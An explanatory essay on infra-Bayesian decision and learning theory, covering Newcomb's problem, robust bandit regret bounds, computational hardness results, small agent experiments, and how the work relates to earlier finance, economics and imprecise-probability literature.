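In Newcomb's problem, a predictor offers an agent two boxes. A transparent box contains 1. An opaque box contains 10 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. The environment therefore responds to the agent's policy, the rule for what it would do after every possible history, whereas an ordinary environment responds only to what the agent has already done.

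In an August 2020 companion post on decision theory, Kosoy and Appel write such a problem as a map Θ that assigns an infradistribution over histories to each policy π. The agent chooses the policy that maximizes the value of the payoff under Θ(π). If the predictor is perfect, taking one box has value 10 and taking both has value 1, so the agent takes one.

Aryal and colleagues programmed an agent that reasons this way and simulated it with an imperfect predictor. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking one box is worth 10α and taking both is worth 11 − 10α, so one box is better when α exceeds 0.55. The simulated agent switches at that threshold. It is given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so the simulations test its decision rule but not learning.

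Most learning methods assume an environment that responds to actions, so Kosoy and Appel translate Θ into one. Murphy first picks a prediction π′ of the agent's policy, and the environment behaves as if this prediction were correct. If the agent acts differently from π′, it goes to a state called Nirvana, where its payoff is infinite or very high. Murphy minimizes the payoff, so he avoids predictions that the agent would contradict.

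| Agent takes | Murphy predicts one box | Murphy predicts both | Worst case | Worst case without Nirvana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one box | 10 | Nirvana | 10 | 0 |
| both boxes | Nirvana | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without Nirvana, Murphy would always leave the opaque box empty and the agent would take both.

The translation fails for a variant called transparent Newcomb, in which the agent can see into both boxes before it chooses. The predictor fills the second box if it expects the agent to take only that box when it sees that the box is full. The policy "take only the second box if it is full, and both if it is empty" has a true payoff of 10. But Murphy can predict "both boxes in either case" and leave the second box empty. The agent then takes both boxes, as predicted, and gets 1. The prediction was wrong about what the agent would do if the second box were full, but the agent never sees it full,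 so it never reaches Nirvana. After translation, this policy is worth no more than always taking both boxes.

Kosoy and Appel rule this out with a condition they call pseudocausality. The condition requires that if Θ(π′) allows a distribution over histories, and π would take the same actions as π′ in every history with positive probability under that distribution, then Θ(π) allows the distribution too. Newcomb's problem satisfies the condition because every history contains the agent's one choice, so the two policies have no history in common. Transparent Newcomb violates it because the history "empty box, takes both" is possible under the second policy and consistent with the first, but Θ doesn't allow it for the first.

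Under this condition the translation gives every policy its original value. Murphy can always predict π correctly, so he can choose any distribution in Θ(π). If he predicts a different policy and still avoids Nirvana, the resulting distribution is also consistent with π, so by pseudocausality Θ(π) already contains it.

Adding a little noise fixes the problem with transparent Newcomb. If the second box is full by accident 1% of the time, Murphy's false prediction sends the agent to Nirvana with probability 0.01. Murphy then gains nothing from the false prediction if 0.99·1 + 0.01·N ≥ 10, where N is the payoff in Nirvana, so N = 901 is enough. Rarer accidents require a larger N, and if the probability is 0, no payoff is large enough. Kosoy and Appel also give a version of the theory in which Nirvana can have an infinitesimal probability, which solves the problem without noise.

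Parts of this have earlier counterparts. In 2009, Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory, which chooses a policy by the consequences of having it and uses ordinary probabilities. Nirvana resembles the "big-M" method in optimisation, which replaces a constraint with a very large penalty for violating it. Here the constraint is that Murphy's prediction must match the agent's policy. The search found no earlier work that combines the map from policies to sets of distributions with a condition for translating it faithfully.

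Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, took up the problem at about the same time. According to Aryal and colleagues, Bell and colleagues showed in 2021 that learners that estimate the value of each action can converge only to ratifiable policies, which are still optimal once the environment has reacted to them. Taking one box isn't ratifiable, because an agent whose opaque box is already full would get 11 by taking both.

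### Regret against a worst-case value

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options, called arms. Kosoy introduced a version called imprecise bandits, which she later renamed robust bandits. A hypothesis h assigns a credal set h(x) to each arm x. In each round, the learner picks an arm x, and an adversary picks any distribution from h(x), where h is the true hypothesis. The learner then sees an outcome y drawn from that distribution and gets a reward r(x, y). The learner knows the list of hypotheses and the reward function, but not which hypothesis is true.

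If the learner knew the true hypothesis h\*, it could guarantee an expected reward per round of

V\* = max over x of min over P in h\*(x) of E_P[r(x, y)].

Its regret over T rounds is how far its expected total reward falls short of this guarantee:

R_T = T·V\* − E[r(x₁, y₁) + … + r(x_T, y_T)].

If the regret grows more slowly than T, the average reward eventually reaches at least V\*, and a lenient adversary can make it higher.

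One of Kosoy's examples is a city that sets its traffic lights every day. Residents drive to the beach or the cinema, and both roads cross a third road. The expected number of leisure trips and the expected traffic on the third road are fixed but unknown. The split between beach and cinema can change daily in ways that nobody can model, and may depend on the lights. Suppose the expected number of trips is 0.8 and the expected traffic on the third road is 0.3, on her scale. If every red and green phase lasts one minute, her formula gives a total waiting time of 0.35 however the residents split. Halving the red phase on the beach road alone reduces this to 0.24 if everyone goes to the beach, but raises it to 0.375 if everyone goes to the cinema. Halving it on both roads gives 0.27 in every case. The learner has to do about as well as the lowest waiting time that can be guaranteed, without knowing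 the 0.8 and the 0.3.

With few arms, this doesn't require a new algorithm. Exp3, a standard algorithm from 2002, earns nearly as much as the best single arm would have earned against the same adversary. That arm would have earned at least V\* per round on average, so Exp3 also has low regret in Kosoy's sense. But its guarantee gets worse as the number of arms grows, so it doesn't cover the city, which has infinitely many ways to set its lights.

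### The bounds of 2024 and 2025

Kosoy's main theorem covers infinitely many arms under four assumptions:

- A credal set restricts only the expected outcome.
- The restriction consists of linear equations.
- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and changes no faster than the outcome does.
- A vector of D_Z numbers describes each hypothesis. The equations are linear in this vector and in the outcome, but they can depend on the arm in any continuous way.

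Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is then at most of order

(R/S)·D_Z²·D_W^(5/6)·√T + D_Z²·C,

where D_W is the number of equations, C is the range of the reward and R is the size of the largest hypothesis vector in a suitable norm. The number S measures how far the solutions of the equations stay from merely touching the edge of the outcome set. When they barely touch it, a small error in the equations can greatly change which outcomes are possible.

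The algorithm is optimistic. It keeps a set of hypotheses that still fit the data, picks the one with the highest worst-case reward, and plays that hypothesis's best arm repeatedly. If the average outcome stays close to what the hypothesis allows, the average reward is at least about that worst-case value, which is no lower than V\* as long as the true hypothesis is still in the set. If the average outcome drifts away, the learner can discard many hypotheses, and this can't happen often. The learner may never identify the true credal set, since the adversary need not use all of it, but it loses reward only when the adversary's behavior is informative.

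The second assumption excludes some very simple beliefs, such as the forecaster's range of 0.3 to 0.6 for the chance of rain. If the only outcomes are rain and dry weather, a linear equation can only fix the chance of rain exactly or leave it unrestricted. A range is an inequality, so the theorem doesn't apply to a list of such ranges. Kosoy shows that inequalities can make learning much harder. In one family of problems whose hypotheses come close to inequalities, regret must grow at least as fast as T^((D−3)/(D−1)), where D is the dimension of the space that contains the arms. For D = 11 this is T^0.8, even though only 13 numbers describe each hypothesis.

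Regret can also be much lower than √T. Suppose a false hypothesis guarantees at least as much reward as the true one, but its best arm is not optimal under the true one. If the expected outcomes the two hypotheses allow on that arm are always at least a fixed distance g > 0 apart, playing it soon reveals the difference. Regret then grows only logarithmically in T.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, drop the linear structure and ask which lists of hypotheses a learner can handle at all. They adapt the decision-estimation coefficient of Foster and colleagues, which measures how much reward a learner must risk before it can tell hypotheses apart. With credal sets, the comparison between hypotheses becomes one-sided, because a larger set allows every distribution in a smaller set inside it, but not the other way round. Appel and Kosoy's upper and lower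 bounds don't match, but together they determine which lists allow regret of order T^(1−α) for some α > 0. For linear robust bandits, they reduce the factor D_Z² to D_Z.

They also treat robust Markov decision processes, in which each action in each state leads to a set of possible distributions over the next state. With S states (no longer the S above), A actions and T episodes of H steps, their regret bound is of order H·√(S³AT) up to logarithms. The best earlier bound was H²·(SAT²)^(1/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower once T exceeds S⁷A/H⁶. With 5 actions and 10 steps, this threshold is 6,400 episodes for 20 states and 500 million for 100 states. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can achieve √T regret in this setting.

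### What a computer can learn quickly

In October 2026, Kosoy and Vinayak Pathak gave the first polynomial-time learner for a linear case with infinitely many arms, in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. The arms and the outcomes each fill a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis restricts the expected outcome y of arm x by equations of the form Cy + Bx + d = 0. As in Kosoy's thesis, the set of solutions must not be tangent, or nearly tangent, to the outcome ball. Regret is of order √T up to logarithmic factors, multiplied by a polynomial in the dimensions, 1/S and the range of the reward. The √T rate is optimal up to logarithmic factors, because ordinary linear bandits, a special case, already require it.

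The learner summarises what it has seen in an ellipsoid. For each arm x and possible average outcome y, the ellipsoid gives a number p(x, y), which is large if the pair looks unlike earlier data. The learner then plays the arm with the highest score

U(x) = min over y of { r(x, y) + w·p(x, y) },

where w is about √T. It keeps playing this arm until n·p(x, ȳ) reaches 1, where ȳ is the average of the n outcomes so far, and then updates the ellipsoid and picks again. The number of such blocks grows only with log T, and each costs at most a multiple of √T. A further error of about 1/√T per round adds another √T in total. Kosoy and Pathak had first proved a bound of T^(2/3) with blocks of fixed length, and report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved it to √T.

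Apart from normalisation, this score has the form of a convex risk measure, expressed in terms of utility rather than loss, with w·p(x, y) as the penalty. The penalty appears in the learner's estimate of an arm, not in the hypotheses, which are credal sets.

Kosoy and Pathak show that small changes to the problem make it intractable:

| Arms | Outcomes | Equations | Efficient learner? |
|---|---|---|---|
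| ball | ball | linear | yes |
| simplex | ball | linear | yes, by running Exp3 on the corners |
| ball | simplex | linear | NP-hard |
| polytope, such as a cube | ball | linear | NP-hard |
| ball | ball | linear in arm, hypothesis and outcome separately | NP-hard |

Here, NP-hard means that a polynomial-time learner with regret of order T^(1−α) would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists think is impossible. In the NP-hard rows, even finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is NP-hard. In the simplex case, for example, the best arm gives the largest cut of a graph, which is the division of its vertices into two groups with the most edges between them.

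The efficient learner doesn't extend to simplices in general, although problems with only a few arms are still easy. This limitation is awkward because the probability distributions over a finite set of outcomes form a simplex, and many of the simplest credal sets, including the one for Ellsberg's urn, are also simplices.

Learning can be hard even when planning is easy. In another of Kosoy and Pathak's constructions, each hypothesis specifies a group of k vertices, and the best arm under that hypothesis is to choose the same group. The adversary shows the learner the same graph in every round. The graph is consistent with every hypothesis whose k vertices are all connected to each other, so a learner with low regret would have to find such a group, which is a well-known NP-complete problem.

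All the hypotheses in these three works are credal sets, the part of infra-Bayesianism with the most predecessors. The theorems about learning do not yet need the more general beliefs that Kosoy and Appel developed in 2020. Kosoy's algorithm and the polynomial-time one don't use the infra-Bayesian update rule either, but instead discard hypotheses or adjust an ellipsoid.

### Predecessors in learning theory

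The idea of measuring regret against a worst-case value came from work on games. O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband studied a player who repeatedly plays an unknown zero-sum game, and compared the player's reward with the value of the game. Their regret bound is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. Kosoy shows that their setting is a special case of hers. She gets a logarithmic bound for some of these games, though with a much worse dependence on the number of strategies.

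Yi Tian and colleagues went further in 2021 by studying games that move between states, with an opponent whose actions the learner can't see. For the learner, each action can lead to various distributions over the next state, so in effect it faces unknown credal sets. The earlier T^(2/3) bound for robust Markov decision processes comes from this work. They also showed that keeping up with the best policy in hindsight can take exponentially many episodes, which is why the learner has to be compared with a worst-case value instead. So for finite numbers of states and actions, Appel and Kosoy improve a known kind of result.

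Shiau Hong Lim, Huan Xu and Shie Mannor studied learning in robust Markov decision processes in 2013. In their setting, some state–action pairs behave randomly with fixed probabilities and others behave adversarially. The learner doesn't know which pairs are adversarial, but it knows the set of distributions each one could follow if it were. Appel and Kosoy call a setting of this kind "a very narrow special case" of theirs, because each set is either a single distribution or already known. Lim, Xu and Mannor's work is still an early example of a learner that finds out where it needs to be pessimistic.

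Other work allows hypotheses that leave something open but doesn't involve choosing arms. In the theory of partial concept classes, by Alon, Hanneke, Holzman and Moran, a hypothesis may leave the label of some examples undefined. Its standard guarantees assume that the data avoid examples where the true hypothesis is undefined, whereas in a robust bandit the adversary controls what the hypothesis leaves open. Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David let each hypothesis give a set of correct labels, and compare the learner with one that knows the true hypothesis but not which label from the set will appear. Kosoy and Pathak say that robust bandits model exactly this in the bandit setting. But Pour and colleagues' paper dates from 2026, two years after Kosoy's thesis, so it is a parallel development rather than a predecessor.

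The closest match in economics is work by Larry Epstein and Kyoungwon Seo. They start from de Finetti's theorem that if someone considers the order of repeated experiments irrelevant, that person reasons as if there were an unknown parameter with a prior probability distribution. In their version, a parameter can be an incomplete theory, which limits what may happen in each experiment without fixing all the probabilities. The agent has an ordinary prior over these theories and assumes the worst case that each one allows. An infra-Bayesian prior over credal sets has the same structure. But Epstein and Seo derive this structure from axioms about preferences, and they don't ask how much an agent loses while it learns which theory is true.

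The regret bound for infinitely many arms with unknown credal sets and the characterisation of which lists of partial hypotheses are learnable both appear to be new. The search found no earlier version of either. Partial hypotheses and regret against a worst-case value are both older ideas.

### The experiments of 2026

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues compared infra-Bayesian agents with ordinary Bayesian ones on small bandit problems. Their agent stores a finite list of a-measures and updates them with the infra-Bayesian rule. With only one a-measure, it behaved the same as a Bayesian agent in four test environments, as it should.

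In Aryal and colleagues' second test, the chance of a reward is between 0.3 and 0.7 on one arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 on the other, and it can change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees at least a 0.4 chance of a reward. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain that each arm's chance was at a particular end of its range, and some of these agents picked the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also pick the second.

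In the main experiment, an agent must learn which of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and which does so with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the better-looking arm also has a small chance of giving a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky and assumes the worst. The Bayesian agents start with a probability of either 0.99 or 0.01 that it is risky. Greedy agents always choose the arm that looks best, while Thompson-sampling agents pick a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and act as if it were true.

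| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior for "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
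| 1% | infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent performs as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior, but it does far worse when nearly all worlds are safe. The paper's title mentions only the agent's worst-case advantage.

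The badly wrong prior also has to give too little probability to the risky world. The regret figures fit runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of catastrophe on the trapped arm. In the risky world, pulling that arm then loses 10 per round on average. A greedy Bayesian that has worked out which arm gives a reward more often will therefore choose the trapped arm only if 0.7 − 10a > 0.3, or a < 0.04, where a is its probability that the world is risky. A Bayesian that started with a = 0.1 would also have avoided the trap.

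The results for safe worlds depend on how one measures regret. Aryal and colleagues compare each agent with the best policy given knowledge of the true world, so the infra-Bayesian agent has a regret of 0.4 in almost every round. Kosoy's benchmark is the worst case over safe and risky worlds, which is 0.3 per round, and the agent achieves this. Her theorems therefore don't guarantee that an agent will stop being cautious in a safe world if its hypotheses never rule out the risky one.

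### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

The agents described so far have a fixed boundary, with actions going out and observations coming in. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy published in late 2021, has no such boundary. Each of its hypotheses covers the physical world and the outputs of programs jointly. These outputs are mathematical facts, but an agent can be uncertain about them until it computes them.

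A construction called the bridge transform is used to determine, from such a hypothesis, which programs the physical world is running. Roughly, a program counts as running if a different output would have been incompatible with the physical state. Suppose a hypothesis says that a screen displays a program's output, and the screen shows 7. An output of 8 would be incompatible with the screen, so the program counts as running. If the screen would be blank whatever the output, nothing in the world depends on the program, and there is no reason to think it ran. The agent's payoff depends on which programs run and what they output, and the agent locates itself by finding its own source code among the running programs.

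Infra-Bayesian physicalism goes beyond credal sets, unlike the learning results. Kosoy uses sets of measures with total weight at most 1 and judges a policy by its largest expected loss. Suppose the loss is 1 − f, where f is a payoff between 0 and 1. Then the value of f under a measure λμ, where μ is a probability measure, is λ·E_μ[f] + b with b = 1 − λ. Beliefs of this form, with λ + b = 1, are the cohomogeneous ones.

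To count as a predecessor, an earlier theory would need to describe a joint belief about physics and the outputs of programs, and give a rule for deriving from that belief which programs are running. Logical induction, by Garrabrant and colleagues (2016), gives probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, but it doesn't explain how a physical system runs a program. Philosophers have long debated when a physical system implements a computation. David Chalmers argued in the 1990s that it depends partly on what the system would have done in other states, which is similar to the idea behind the bridge transform. But his criterion applies to a system whose workings we already know, while the bridge transform has to start from an agent's uncertain beliefs about the world.

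## What did working apart from the earlier literature gain and cost?

Because they worked apart from the earlier literature, Kosoy and Appel repeated some proofs, spent about a month on a definition they later dropped, and lost many readers. Working apart probably also made it easier to give up cash-additivity, and it let them start from a question about learning that researchers in finance were not asking. The losses are better documented than the gains. A search of their posts, comments and interviews found no mention of convex risk measures or variational preferences, so they may never have met either theory under its usual name.

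### When Kosoy and Appel met each field

Kosoy had used closed convex sets of distributions as hypotheses before 2020, in work on forecasting with "incomplete models". She and Appel explain that the infra-Bayesian sequence began as an attempt to summarise that work in one short post, and grew over five months. In the first technical post, they write that they found imprecise probability and Peng's nonlinear expectations only after developing the ideas independently. Kosoy gave a slightly different account in March 2021 on AXRP, a podcast on alignment research. She said she had taken the idea from imprecise probability, although she had read little about it and had probably heard only a vague description. So the general idea may have come from the older field, while Kosoy and Appel worked out the theorems on their own.

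| Earlier work | First mention found |
|---|---|
| Imprecise probability as a field | August 2020 |
| Peng's nonlinear expectations | August 2020 |
| Walley's lower previsions | December 2020 |
| Concave functionals in economics, without names | March 2021 |
| Gilboa and Schmeidler's update rule of 1993 | discussion under a post of March 2022 |
| Levi's credal sets | October 2026 |
| Variational preferences | none |
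| Convex risk measures | none |

Both fields they named in August 2020 already had published links to finance. The first chapter of Peng's book is called "Sublinear Expectations and Risk Measures". In imprecise probability, Pelessoni and Vicig's *Coherent Risk Measures and Upper Previsions* (2001) showed that coherent risk measures, which Artzner and his colleagues had introduced two years earlier, are a special case of Walley's upper previsions.

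Appel and Kosoy did not connect their 2025 theory to the finance literature, even though they give an AI system that manages an investment portfolio as one of three possible uses. Their introduction relates the theory to robust Markov decision processes and zero-sum games, and mentions imprecise probability in a footnote.

### Repeated proofs and a discarded definition

Kosoy and Appel proved the duality theorem and many results on credal sets that were already known. It is hard to say how much time they lost by doing so, because finding a theorem in another field and translating it also takes time, and they needed to understand the proofs to extend them.

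The proofs can be short. *Simple Proofs of the Variational and Multiple Priors Representations* (Ball, 2023) derives the economists' version with penalties from the algebraic Hahn–Banach theorem, without a topology on the space of acts. This proof appeared too late for Kosoy and Appel to use, and it covers only λ = 1. Still, the parts of their own proof that they called nightmares came from restricting payoffs to between 0 and 1, which Föllmer and Schied had never done.

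Appel wrote in the follow-up post that he had spent a month trying to make the supremum, the free product and the distance between beliefs work under that restriction before giving up. He and Kosoy also changed their minds about three times over which points upper completion should add.

The signed measures that came with the restriction caused a further problem. The first technical post used the KR metric to define convergence for signed measures, and Kosoy and Appel later replaced it with weak convergence, which requires the value of every continuous payoff function to converge. The two agree for ordinary measures on a compact space but not for signed ones. For example, the signed measure on the unit interval with weight n at the point 1/n² and weight −n at 0 has a KR distance of 1/n from the zero measure, which vanishes as n grows. But the payoff function √x has the value n·(1/n) = 1 for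 every n, so the measures don't converge weakly to zero.

The definition used in finance would have avoided these difficulties, but it may not have suited Kosoy and Appel in 2020. They wanted to describe agents with bounded utility, for which 0 and 1 are natural endpoints. Appel also mentions a class of infradistributions, related to scoring rules for forecasts, that behaves well only in the restricted setting.

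### Readers who gave up

Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy warned at the start that their posts build new concepts on earlier ones and that nobody could read them in a single sitting. One forum reviewer called the sequence their favourite work of 2020 on the foundations of agency, but admitted to not understanding it. A newsletter writer could summarise it only after hearing Kosoy's interview. *Imprecise Probability I*, a forum post, explains credal sets through the gap between the prices at which someone will buy and sell a bet. Its author adds that infradistributions generalise credal sets, but admits to not yet fully understanding how.

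In March 2022 Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, advertised a job for someone to explain the theory. Rogers (2022), in *Infrabayesianism*, shared the advertisement on a forum for category theorists. He wrote that AI safety research is so fragmented that few people can follow its most advanced mathematical frameworks. A year later a forum post offered $500 for an explanation in the language of game theory. Appel wrote a set of exercises but reported getting little feedback because few people had worked through them.

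The new vocabulary made the earlier literature harder for readers to find. One reader who commented on Demski's advertisement had stopped after four posts, searched for videos about "inframeasure theory", found none, and concluded that the sequence was original research that would take decades to become widely known. A search for "imprecise probability" or "coherent risk measure" would have led to textbooks.

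Other readers would probably have struggled anyway. One said they knew some linear algebra but no measure theory and very little topology. Such a reader would also struggle with Föllmer and Schied.

Diffractor and Vanessa no longer recommend their sequence as an introduction, because its notation is obsolete and they did not write it for teaching. They instead recommend Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which starts with credal sets and later introduces new terms such as "supra-MDPs" and "contributions". Supra-MDPs are essentially robust Markov decision processes. Contributions are measures with a total weight of at most 1, which El Karoui and Ravanelli used for cash-subadditive risk measures in 2009. A student who learns only the new names has no easy way to find the older results.

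### Examples and penalties left unused

Finance could also have supplied worked examples, such as the entropic risk measure and expected shortfall. Expected shortfall, a coherent risk measure that bank regulators use, averages the worst share σ of outcomes. Its credal set contains every distribution whose density relative to a fixed base distribution is at most 1/σ. For instance, suppose a fair die pays its number and σ is 1/3. Murphy can then at most triple the probability of any face, from 1/6 to 1/2. He puts probability 1/2 on each of the two lowest faces, so the die is worth 1.5, the average of its worst third.

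In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak describe exactly this credal set as the set of choices open to a "smoothed adversary", a term from online learning. They do not mention expected shortfall in that discussion.

Penalties are the more important omission, because they bear on the problem that started infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy has explained what a given penalty guarantees, but not how to choose one. Economists proposed a way to choose in August 2020, the month of the first infra-Bayesian posts. In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, a group that included Maccheroni and Marinacci considers someone who has a set of models and suspects that all of them are wrong. The penalty for any other distribution P is its distance from the nearest model in the set:

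α(P) = min over models q of c(P, q),

where c measures distance. The models themselves have a penalty of 0. The agent then takes the worst case over all distributions, with these penalties added. This is a special case of variational preferences.

Suppose c is relative entropy for the forecaster who puts the chance of rain between 0.3 and 0.6. A bet that pays 0.1 on rain is then worth 0.029, almost the same as the 0.030 that the credal set alone gives. A bet that pays 1 is worth 0.210, well below the credal set's 0.3, because the larger stake makes it worthwhile for Murphy to go well outside the range. He lowers the chance of rain to 0.136 and incurs a penalty of 0.074.

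Suppose the true chance is 0.2, outside the range. The credal set gave a lower bound of 0.3 on the larger bet's expected payoff, but the true expected payoff is only 0.2. The penalty for a chance of 0.2 is 0.026, so the economists' version gives a lower bound of 0.210 − 0.026, or about 0.184, which holds. General infradistributions can express the same belief. But the economists' version ranks options for a single decision and does not say how an agent should learn.

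### What the separation may have made possible

Cash-additivity is natural for someone who measures capital. Kosoy and Appel started instead with an agent that must stick to its plans after an observation, which led them to a λ that can differ from 1. Hanany and Klibanoff, who knew the economics well, rejected the same update rule to stay within a familiar class of preferences. This is the best evidence that working apart from the earlier literature helped Kosoy and Appel.

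This evidence is inconclusive, because others in finance, including El Karoui and Ravanelli, also gave up cash-additivity. The extra freedom has also been less useful than one might expect, since the regret bounds published so far use only credal sets.

The case is stronger for learning. Economists have asked whether two investors with different convex risk measures come to agree in the long run, but they assumed that both already agree about which events are certain and which are impossible. The Bayesian theorem on the merging of opinions has a similar condition. It guarantees that a Bayesian's predictions approach the truth if every event to which the prior assigns probability zero really is impossible.

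An example from AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) shows how easily this condition fails. A Bayesian who knows nothing about the bits that appear on odd days might treat them as independent fair coin flips. Suppose the bits are independent but only a third are ones. The prior gave probability 1 to a long-run share of one half, and therefore probability 0 to the true share of one third, so the theorem no longer applies. A hypothesis that places no constraint on the odd-day bits still contains the true distribution.

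Economists had already met the problem of learning when the truth lies outside one's hypotheses, in game theory. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who learn about each other's strategies eventually play close to an equilibrium, provided that each player's prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning some weight on what the others really do. Kosoy and Pathak explain why this condition is hard to meet. Suppose that Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against the whole class may lie outside it, and if Bob plays such a strategy, Alice's assumption is false. The sources found here do not connect this problem with risk measures.

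Infra-Bayesianism also represented Newcomb's problem as a map from policies to beliefs, a form economists had not used. Here too, older mathematics could have saved a step. Kosoy told AXRP that she first introduced Nirvana, the state of infinite payoff for an agent that falsifies a prediction, as an ad hoc device. She and Appel later noticed that an empty set of distributions has the same effect, since the minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention. Convex analysts have long expressed constraints in this way, with a function that is 0 where the constraint holds and infinite elsewhere.

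### From "imprecise" to "robust"

The recent papers use more of other researchers' terms. In 2024 Kosoy called her learning problem "imprecise bandits", after imprecise probability. Appel and Kosoy changed this to "robust bandits" in 2025, a name closer to robust Markov decision processes, the nearest existing work in reinforcement learning. In October 2026 Kosoy and Pathak cited Levi and Walley, along with Gilboa and Schmeidler's result that natural axioms about preferences lead to worst-case choice.

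The notation also changed. In the 2020 posts, □X stands for the set of all infradistributions on X, but in the 2025 and 2026 papers it stands for credal sets alone. This makes the papers easier for outsiders to follow, partly because they leave out the more general objects. Some outsiders already place the theory within an older field. The *infra-Bayesianism* entry in nLab, an online reference work for mathematicians, lists it under imprecise probability.

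The search found no finance papers that cite infra-Bayesian work. Even Ferrari and colleagues, who had the most obvious reason to cite it, do not. The search did not cover all citations, so there may be exceptions.

### How unusual was it?

Several fields had reached the same worst-case representation, or something close to it, before 2020:

| Date | Who | Field | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Huber | robust statistics | credal set, finitely many outcomes |
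| 1989 | Gilboa and Schmeidler | economics | credal set |
| 1991 | Walley | imprecise probability | credal set |
| 1999 | Artzner and colleagues | finance | credal set |
| 2000 | Heath | finance | penalties, finitely many outcomes |
| 2002 | Föllmer and Schied | finance | penalties |
| 2002 | Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin | finance | penalties |
| 2003 | Pelessoni and Vicig | imprecise probability | penalties |
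| 2006 | Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini | economics | penalties |

Some rows are not independent discoveries. Pelessoni and Vicig, for example, had been studying risk measures since at least 2001. But Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin reached convex risk measures in parallel with Föllmer and Schied, who credit Heath with the finite case. Rockafellar found that researchers in finance had not known the convex analysis behind their theorem. Even Ball, an economist writing about a central theorem of decision theory, thanks a colleague for pointing out a 1998 note by Marinacci.

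These cases show that independent discovery is common here, but we can't calculate its rate from them, because someone who finds the older theorem in time usually cites it and so never appears in such a list.

Kosoy and Appel are more unusual in how long they seem to have gone without connecting their work with convex risk measures. They acknowledged imprecise probability in their first posts, but more than six years later the search still found no sign that they had made this other connection. By comparison, Pelessoni and Vicig connected coherent risk measures with Walley's theory within two years.

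### Avoidable duplication or productive independence?

The main argument that the duplication was avoidable is that the older work was close at hand. Kosoy and Appel cited Peng's book at the outset, and it would have led them to coherent risk measures and from there to convex ones. They could then have used an existing definition for payoffs of any size, a proof of the duality theorem for λ = 1 and a set of examples. They would still have had to prove the theorem for other values of λ, or find the 2015 paper by Cheridito and colleagues.

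The argument that working independently helped Kosoy and Appel depends on how they handled the update rule. They were not committed to a familiar class of preferences, so they could keep the rule and enlarge the class. They also worked out most of the formula for composing beliefs with λ ≤ 1 before researchers in mathematical finance did.

The two readings are compatible because they concern different parts of the theory. The duplication reading fits the duality theorem and the results on credal sets, and the independence reading fits the update of a-measures. Nobody can say whether Kosoy and Appel would still have enlarged the class if they had read Föllmer and Schied in the spring of 2020. They might have accepted cash-additivity with the rest, or they might have seen at once that an update breaks it. The only lost time they recorded is Appel's month. Nobody can count the economists and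 mathematicians who might have joined the work if they had recognised its subject, either.

For the learning results, working apart from finance may have made little difference, because both credal sets and the measure of regret were available outside finance.
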